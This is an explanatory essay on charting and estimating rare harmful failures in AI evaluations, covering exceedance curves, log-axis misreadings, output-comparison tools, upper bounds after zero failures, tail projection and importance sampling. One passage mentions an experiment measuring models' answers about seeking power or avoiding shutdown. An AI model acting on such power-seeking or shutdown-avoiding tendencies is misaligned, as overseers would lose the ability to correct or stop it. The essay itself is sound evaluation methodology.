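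Even a very rare class gets at least one pixel in each region where it occurs. Suppose a region contains 10,000 runs, six of them failures, and the software fills 50 pixels there. The failures' proportional share would be 0.03 of a pixel, but they get a whole one, so they make up 2% of the coloured pixels and only 0.06% of the runs. This guarantee helps people find failures, but people can't read a failure rate from the colours.

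Twenty students, eight of them with research experience in visualisation or computer graphics, tested *PixelatedScatter* against several other designs, using seven large data sets on canvases 600, 1,200 and 1,800 pixels wide. They judged which of two regions contained more points, and were right almost 90% of the time with *PixelatedScatter*. It did best at every canvas size, but the differences between methods were statistically significant only on the smallest.

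In the outlier task, participants had to identify which of five regions contained a given class. Two simpler methods worked best on the smallest canvas, with *PixelatedScatter* close behind. Accuracy fell for every method as the canvas grew, but more slowly for *PixelatedScatter*.

In this study, an outlier was a point whose class differed from its neighbours', like a failure among harmless runs with similar scores. The six failures in the example are isolated, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about failures like them.

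### The exceedance curve

An exceedance curve leaves out the second score, but readers can take a failure rate directly from its height. For each harmfulness score *x*, it shows the share of runs that scored *x* or higher:

E(*x*) = (number of runs with harmfulness of at least *x*) / *n*,

where *n* is the total number of runs. The curve starts at 100% and can only fall. On a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap between 0.1% and 1% is as large as the gap between 10% and 100%.

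If the ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the example has roughly the values below. The heights are for a chart 400 pixels tall, and the logarithmic axis runs from 0.1% to 100%.

| Harmfulness | Runs at or above it | Share of runs | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 503 | 50% | 201 pixels | 360 pixels |
| 20 | 164 | 16% | 66 pixels | 295 pixels |
| 25 | 29 | 2.9% | 12 pixels | 195 pixels |
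| 30 | 7 | 0.7% | 3 pixels | 113 pixels |
| 80 | 6 | 0.6% | 2 pixels | 104 pixels |
| 98 | 1 | 0.1% | under 1 pixel | 0 pixels |

The exceedance curve falls steeply until a score of about 30, then stays flat at 0.6%, the observed failure rate, until the mildest failure at 82. This flat part is a quarter of the way up the chart. A density curve is also flat across this gap, but its height is almost zero, so it looks as if there are no scores beyond it. The exceedance curve also shows that the threshold hardly matters here, since any value from about 35 to 82 would give the same six failures.

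An exceedance curve has no bandwidth to choose, unlike a density plot on a logarithmic scale, and its axis has a natural starting point at one run in *n*. Doubling the failure rate raises the flat part of the curve by 40 pixels, whatever the original rate. Systems with different numbers of runs need a common axis, or the same rate will appear at different heights.

Typical behaviour is harder to see, because the less harmful half of the runs occupies only the top 40 pixels. The far end of the curve is also imprecise, because only one of the 1,000 runs scored 98, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.003% to 0.56% for the true rate. An evaluator can draw such intervals as a band around the whole curve.

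### What readers find hard about logarithmic axes

Even experts often misread logarithmic axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* describes a survey by Menge and colleagues of members of the largest US organisation of professional ecologists. In that survey, 93% interpreted graphs with linear axes correctly, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. An exceedance curve may be somewhat easier to read because only one of its axes is logarithmic.

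Two other studies tested how well people read growth curves on linear and logarithmic scales. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* found that, among about 2,000 participants, those who saw a linear scale understood the graphs better and made better predictions. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with a linear scale correctly answered about 90% of the questions that involved describing a graph. But about 40% chose the wrong answer when they had to compare curves and predict future growth, and the logarithmic scale was more helpful for those tasks.

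The two studies' results conflict on predictions, but both favour the linear scale for reading what a graph shows. Finding a failure rate on an exceedance curve is a reading task, so the evidence is discouraging for log scales. *Is my visualization better than yours?* also reports that people read the small tick marks between the labelled values on a log scale as if they were evenly spaced on a linear one.

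Reading the logarithmic axis of an exceedance curve as if it were linear makes rates between the labels look higher than they are. For example, the 0.6% level is 78% of the way from the 0.1% label to the 1% label, so someone who assumed a linear scale between those labels would read about 0.8%. At worst, this mistake makes a rate look a little under twice its true size.

A reader who ignored the labels could make a much larger mistake, such as concluding that a quarter of runs fail because the line is a quarter of the way up the chart. Printing "0.6% (6 of 1,000)" where the curve crosses the threshold should prevent this. Labelling the axis "1 in 10", "1 in 100" and "1 in 1,000" may also help, though none of these studies tested such labels on an exceedance curve.

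### When the outputs are texts

A judge's scores leave out what the system wrote, so an evaluator who wants to see how the texts vary has to compare the texts themselves, and reading a thousand of them is slow. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks, ten of them PhD students. The researchers often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, but found long lists overwhelming. They considered outliers rare but disproportionately important for reliability and safety. One researcher had asked her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find unusual behaviour.

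Reif and colleagues then built GROVE, a tool that merges many outputs into one graph. It splits each output into words and links them in order to form a chain. It then merges words from different outputs if they are identical or similar in meaning, unless their positions in their sentences are far apart or merging them would create a loop. Each output remains visible as a continuous line through the graph. Words that occur in many outputs are larger and closer to the centre, and a list beside the graph contains the full texts.

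The researchers compared the graph with a plain list in three studies. Participants recruited online acted as game designers working on prompts for monsters and places. Each participant used both displays.

| Task | People analysed | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more diverse | 36 | graph | 12 points (3 to 21) |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | list | 6 points (1.5 to 10) |
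| Compare two sets of 20 outputs | 40 | list | 10 points (4 to 16) |

The graph was better for judging overall variety, and the list was better for details such as how often a name appeared. The result for a single set is less certain than the others because it excludes 18 of the original 44 participants, who ran out of time on one display. Most participants liked the idea of using both displays together, but the studies didn't test that combination.

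These results don't measure how well people notice rare failures, because a set of 20 outputs would usually contain none at the example's rate of 0.6%. An output with a true rate of 5% appears in such a set only 64% of the time, and one with a rate below about 3.4% is more likely than not to be missing. People's ratings of how well they understood rare or unusual outputs did not differ significantly between the two displays in any of the studies. Reif and colleagues acknowledge that even hundreds of outputs can miss rare behaviour, and that adding more can make the graph tangled.

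Some features of GROVE could hide failures that are in the sample. A phrase that occurs in six of 1,000 outputs would be small and far from the centre. The tool has a slider called "hide longtail" that fades words found in only a few outputs, so an evaluator who used it to tidy the graph might fade the words that make an answer dangerous. GROVE also compares very common words by their neighbours instead of by the words themselves. If its list of common words includes "not" and "very", as many such lists do, "is not safe" and "is very safe" could share a path, although the full texts would still show the difference.

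*Visualizing textual distributions of repeated LLM responses to characterize LLM knowledge*, by Brath, Bradley and Jonker, includes one display that keeps rare responses visible and another that can omit them. For the first, they asked ChatGPT 60 times to continue a little-quoted passage from *Alice in Wonderland* and printed each response on its own row, sorted by the number of words that matched the book. Both extremes were visible: the best response had 138 correct words, and 29 responses had none. For broader topics, they collected 1,000 responses and summarised them in a mind map, which included a name only if it occurred more than 3% as often as the most frequent one. If the most frequent name occurred 900 times, the cut-off would be 27, and a name that occurred only in six dangerous answers would be left out.

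An evaluator can also sort outputs from most to least harmful, so that the six failures come first, and use a graph or mind map only to summarise the other 994.

### One figure for the example

The chart for the example should have quality on the horizontal axis and harmfulness on the vertical axis, because a failure's quality score is part of what makes it dangerous. The first step is to separate the 994 ordinary runs from the six failures at the threshold of 80, so that unusual but harmless runs aren't marked as failures.

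The software then draws a density estimate of the ordinary runs alone, in shades of one pale colour on a linear scale, and marks the 95% contour with a line. Including the failures would widen the bandwidths, and they would be invisible in the shading anyway. The shading shows where ordinary scores concentrate, which overlapping dots would hide. The caption must state that the shading and contour describe only ordinary runs.

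Each failure gets one dark mark, the same size as the others, placed at its exact scores without jitter. Six marks are few enough to count, and their positions show that one failure had a quality score of 90. A horizontal line at 80 shows why these runs count as failures. The marks should be hollow until a person has checked the runs.

The chart prints "6 of 1,000 runs (0.6%; 95% interval 0.22% to 1.30%)" beside the marks. Readers need the total because the shading doesn't show how many runs it contains, and the Clopper-Pearson interval shows how uncertain the rate is. Printing these figures on the chart is safer than leaving them to the caption, since captions in the boulder experiment only partly corrected people's impressions of the picture.

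Finally, each mark links to the transcript of its run, because an engineer can't tell from a score of 90 what the system did or whether the judge made a mistake. In print, the evaluator can number the marks from 1 to 6 and reproduce the transcripts under the same numbers. Links to a few randomly chosen ordinary runs would show what the system normally writes.

### Whether separate marks exaggerate the failures

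The figure gives the six failures in a thousand runs somewhat more space than their frequency warrants. On a chart 400 pixels square, the area inside the 95% contour is about 13,000 square pixels. Six marks with a diameter of 6 pixels would make up about 1.3% of the combined area of the contour and marks, roughly twice the observed failure rate.

Single marks can also influence readers more than they should, as the hurricane tracks did. Correll cites a related finding by Newburger and colleagues, who call it the umbrella effect. When people estimated the shape of a distribution from individual values, they stretched it to cover every value, and so overestimated how much lay in the tails. Readers of the combined figure might similarly imagine runs spread across the gap between the main cloud and the failures, where the example has none.

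Leaving out the marks would be worse, because overestimating the failure rate by a factor of two is a smaller mistake than concluding that the system never fails. Readers who doubt their visual impression can also check it against the printed count, although no experiment has tested whether this corrects their impression at rates this low.

The evaluator can also reduce the exaggeration by drawing smaller failure marks. Each ordinary run accounts for about 13 square pixels inside the contour, the area of a dot about 4 pixels wide. If the failures are dots of that size, their share of the area matches their share of the runs. With 10,000 runs and 60 failures, 6-pixel marks would make up more than 11% of the area, while matching dots would be little more than 1 pixel wide and easy to miss. Making the chart three times as wide and as tall would bring the matching dots back to about 4 pixels.

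## Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose an evaluator runs the system from the example only 100 times. More than half of such batches contain no failures, and their scatterplots show no runs above the threshold. A perfectly safe system would produce the same picture. The evaluator can't tell the two systems apart by changing the marks or colours, but can calculate how high the failure rate could still be. With stronger assumptions, the evaluator can also estimate rates far too low for an ordinary sample to reveal.

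### The rule of three

Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of no failure in *n* independent runs, to 5% gave the number of runs needed to see a failure. When *n* is fixed, the same equation gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After no failures, the rule gives 3% for 100 runs and 0.3% for 1,000, close to the exact values of 2.95% and 0.299%. For 20 runs it gives 15%, slightly above the exact value of 13.9%.

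The rule puts the whole 5% on one side. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is about 3.7/*n*, or 0.37% for 1,000 runs. Either convention is acceptable, but the caption has to name the one used.

The bound falls so slowly that ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. If a company tests a system 1,000 times without a failure and then deploys it at a million runs a day, the test results are still compatible with almost 3,000 failures a day.

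Clustered failures weaken the bound further. If the 1,000 runs came from 20 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each prompt, the bound under a beta-binomial model would be about 0.86%, nearly three times as high. A judge that misses failures also weakens the bound. If it catches only one in five, 1,000 runs without a flag rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%.

### Drawing a count of zero

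In a bar chart of failure rates, a system with no observed failures has a bar of zero height. Readers can easily take this to mean the system never fails, and the bar looks the same after 20 runs as after 20,000. Suppose one system has no failures in 100 runs and another has six in 1,000. The first looks safer, although its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, five times the second system's observed rate. Error bars of 1.96 standard errors don't help, because they also have zero length when the count is zero.

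A better chart has a thin line from zero up to the bound, with a cap at the top and the label "0 of 1,000 runs; 95% upper bound 0.30%". The cap should not have a dot, because readers would mistake the dot for an estimate. On a logarithmic axis, the line can become an arrow that starts at the bound and points down, which is how astronomers draw upper limits.

In a scatterplot, the evaluator can give the empty region above the threshold a flat, pale tint and print the same label inside it. This shows that the region is part of the test and that no run landed there. On a logarithmic exceedance curve, the line falls off the bottom of the chart before it reaches the threshold. The evaluator can add a band whose upper edge continues at 0.30% to a score of 80, to show that failure is still possible.

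Readers might also make the opposite mistake and treat 0.30% as the estimated failure rate, even though a system that never fails would have the same bound. The boulder, bus and hurricane experiments didn't include charts with a count of zero, so they can't show how common either mistake is.

### Projecting from the riskiest queries

A single harmless output gives little information about how likely a harmful one was. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the probability that each test query produces a particular behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They then project the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested the company's own models.

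The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, by solving ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, and convert this score back to a probability.

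The line implies that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the probability will be about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

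The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which gives an approximately straight line far enough into the tail. They support this choice with an analogy to training, where a model's error falls predictably with more computation. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy doesn't prove that the tail has this shape, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

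For the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. To save computation, they mostly used the probability the model assigned to one specified sentence, which software can calculate without sampling outputs.

They compared the method with a log-normal fit. The fit uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the shape of its tail. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

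| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, with one output per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit was clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The tail fit underestimated the highest probability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

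In a smaller test that was closer to an ordinary evaluation, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 outputs for each query and counted those that contained a key term. For sets of up to 10,000 queries, the predicted highest probability was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (an error of 0.17 in base-10 logarithms). Assuming that the highest probability in the test set would never be exceeded gave an error of a factor of three (0.47).

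The advantage over the log-normal fit did not hold in every experiment. In one, models answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two fits were about equally accurate.

This method needs many different queries. The example's 1,000 runs all share one task, so they have only one elicitation probability and no tail of riskier queries to extrapolate from.

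### Drawing a projection

Jones and colleagues' opening chart leaves the tested range white and shades the forecast range. The shading helps, but a solid line running through both ranges would still make the forecast look like data.

A clearer design has the number of queries on a logarithmic horizontal axis and a vertical line where testing stopped. Filled dots to the left of this line show the measured probabilities. To the right, a dashed line without dots shows the projection, because a dot there would look like a measurement. The vertical axis needs the label "probability for the riskiest query", or readers may mistake a projected 1.7% for the failure rate across all queries.

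The projection also needs a measure of uncertainty, which Jones and colleagues leave for future work. An evaluator could resample the test queries, refit the line each time and draw a band around the resulting lines. This band would reflect only sampling variation, not the possibility that the tail has a different shape. Adding the log-normal projection as a second dashed line would show how much the projection depends on the assumed shape. The caption could read: "Dots: highest probabilities among 1,000 tested queries. Dashed lines: projections beyond the test, using two assumed tail shapes."

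### Sampling where failures are likely

Projection avoids running the larger test. Another approach is to run more of the inputs that tend to cause failures and then correct for having chosen them. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If *P*(*z*) is the probability of input *z* in the original distribution and *Q*(*z*) is its probability in the targeted one, the estimated failure rate is

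(1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*z*ᵢ) × *P*(*z*ᵢ)/*Q*(*z*ᵢ),

where *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio *P*/*Q* is the sample's weight. An input that the evaluator draws 500 times too often has a weight of 1/500.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used this method on school mathematics problems, so their failures are wrong answers, not harmful ones. They wrote nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, each of which gave roughly 100,000 problems. Three models answered each problem several times, and a failure meant that the answer chosen by majority vote was wrong.

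The failures were very unevenly spread. In one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, came from problems that contained the fraction 2/7. The researchers found such patterns with software that drew problems at random, noted which values were common among the failures and made those values more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, the software mixed some of the original distribution back in. If the original distribution makes up 10% of the mix, *Q* is at least a tenth of *P* everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10.

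Kim and colleagues checked the method against plain random sampling by repeating each estimate on 100 sets of samples and comparing the results with a failure rate from a billion random draws. They reported only settings in which at least 98 of the 100 intervals, each with a nominal confidence of 99%, contained that rate. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't apply this filter, so the reported results may be somewhat better than a new user would get.

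Plain sampling needed between 0.95 and 156 times as many samples to reach the same precision. Both extremes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On one template, the factor was 156 with voting over 16 answers, but only about 1.1 with voting over four. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target.

Precise estimates of failure rates can reveal differences between models that a normal chart would not show. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. A plain sample of 1,000 problems would contain no failures 78% of the time for the first model and 54% of the time for the second.

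For combinations with no failures, Kim and colleagues drew an error bar from zero to 0.00053%, the two-sided 99% limit for a million draws. This is far better than showing only a zero, but the draws came from a fixed store of 16 to 40 outputs per problem. Ten million draws from the same store would have lowered the limit tenfold without adding any evidence about the model.

The weights can also apply to outputs. Angell and colleagues sample responses from an altered model that is more likely to produce harmful ones, then weight the responses to estimate how often the original model would produce harmful ones.

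### Reaching severe responses in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, which estimates how often a model's responses pass a severity threshold when prompts come from a stated distribution. It needs only the model's responses to prompts. The researchers measured extremely long answers, of at least 20,000 tokens, and extremely repetitive ones, which waste computing time but are not dangerous in themselves.

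RARETRAP first defines the distribution by drawing 200 random numbers and using a fixed rule to turn them into a 40-token prompt. The rule depends on how a second language model, the surrogate, represents tokens as numbers. The prompts need not resemble anything a user would write.

It then approaches the threshold in stages. From 1,000 random prompts, it keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. Small random changes to these produce 900 more samples, and the software rejects any change that takes the response back below the level of the original 100. It repeats the selection until at least a tenth of the samples pass the final threshold. Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1. For the model OLMo-3-7B, the first two stages reached answers of 479 and 992 tokens, and 38.5% of the next set reached 20,000. The estimated probability was therefore

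0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.385%.

This took 2,800 evaluations. The same number of plain random prompts would have produced about 11 very long answers. The method is more useful for rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.034% from 3,700 evaluations, and that many random prompts would have produced only about one very long answer.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain random sampling in four cases. In each case, the average estimate from five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from plain sampling. This is a much smaller check than Kim and colleagues', and Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities it covered. They also acknowledge that ties, such as many answers of the same length, can bias the estimate at each stage.

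### Showing weighted samples

Targeted samples create the opposite problem to an empty chart. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 targeted samples, of which 300 fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.002. The estimated failure rate is

300 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.06%.

An ordinary scatterplot of these samples makes the failure rate look 500 times higher.

| Display | What it shows | Apparent failure rate |
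|---|---|---|
| Equal dots | 300 failures among 1,000 dots | 30% |
| Dot area proportional to weight | failures less than half a pixel wide | 0% |
| 1,000 dots resampled by weight | no failures in 55% of charts | 0%, or at least 0.1% |
| Separate panels | a printed rate, and the 300 failures alone | 0.06% |

Making dot area proportional to weight gives each group the correct share of the ink, as long as the dots don't overlap. But the weights should average about 1 over all the samples, so the 700 harmless ones have an average weight of about 1.4, roughly 700 times that of a failure. If a typical harmless dot is 10 pixels wide, a failure is 0.4 pixels wide. Making the failures 2 pixels wide would require harmless dots more than 50 pixels wide, and the total area of 700 such dots would be about ten times that of a 400-by-400-pixel chart.

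Resampling by weight produces a set that behaves like an ordinary sample, so it also loses the rare failures. A set of 1,000 contains 0.6 failures on average. Drawing 10,000 would give about six, but the harmless dots would be copies of the same 700 samples, printed on top of one another. A reader would see six failures among about 706 dots, which suggests a failure rate of 0.85%, 14 times too high.

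Separate panels work better because no single set of dots can show both how often these failures happen and how varied they are. The first panel, titled "How often", should give the estimate with its interval, 0.054% to 0.066%. It could also include an icon array of 10,000 symbols, six of them dark. The second, titled "What it looks like", should plot the quality and harmfulness of the 300 failures without harmless samples. Its caption should explain that the evaluator searched for these failures and that their number doesn't show how common they are.

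The second panel can still mislead if the weights differ. Suppose 200 failures of one kind each have a weight of 0.001, and 100 of another kind each have a weight of 0.004. The first kind makes up two-thirds of the dots but only a third of the failure rate. Here the evaluator can make each dot's area proportional to its weight, because a fourfold difference in area is easy to see and the smaller dots stay visible.

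### How much the estimates depend on their assumptions

The interval in the first panel is so narrow that matching its precision would take more than 700,000 ordinary runs. However, the interval covers only the failures that the targeted search found. If the system also failed on another 0.05% of inputs, and the search could reach these only through the 10% of samples it draws from the original distribution, a set of 1,000 targeted samples would miss them all about 95% of the time. The true failure rate would then be 0.11%, well outside the interval, and the chart would show no sign of this. If one such failure did appear, its weight of 10 would raise the estimate by one percentage point.

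Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on failures being concentrated. If failures are spread widely, the search may do no better than random sampling. They argue that the concentration they measured supports the assumption, but they tested only small models on mathematics, and they say that safety still needs study.

A different objection to RARETRAP is that its estimates depend heavily on the prompts. For the model Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated probability of a very long answer was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% with a different surrogate. With a third model, increasing how many random numbers determined each prompt from 100 to 400 raised the estimate sevenfold. Eshra and colleagues reply that changing the prompt distribution changes the quantity being measured, so there is no single failure rate that the estimates should match. They describe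 their results as reference measures for comparing models and "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

This is a reasonable reply, since any failure rate depends on the test conditions. Comparisons between models still need to hold up when the distribution changes. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent models with the same two surrogates, and their order stayed the same for both behaviours, which is encouraging but very little evidence. A chart of these estimates should label its axis "share of prompts from the reference distribution" instead of "failure rate", because readers would probably assume a "failure rate" applied to real users.

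The assumed shape of a tail is harder to defend, because nobody can check it beyond the range of the data. In the example, an evaluator who saw only the 994 ordinary runs could fit a bell curve to their harmfulness scores, extend it to the threshold of 80, and calculate a failure rate of less than one in 10^38. The real failures don't come from the tail of that curve, so fitting it more carefully would not predict them.

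Jones and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting only the ten highest scores, but they acknowledge that using so few points makes the forecast sensitive to the particular test set, which may not reach the true tail. They also assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries, whereas people trying to misuse a system will adapt to it. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while real systems receive billions of queries. They expect the same line to extend that far but did not test this.

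A high forecast is therefore a good reason to investigate a system further, but a low one is a weak reason to release it. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real queries after release. The filled dots on the chart would then extend into the shaded region, showing whether they follow the dashed line.
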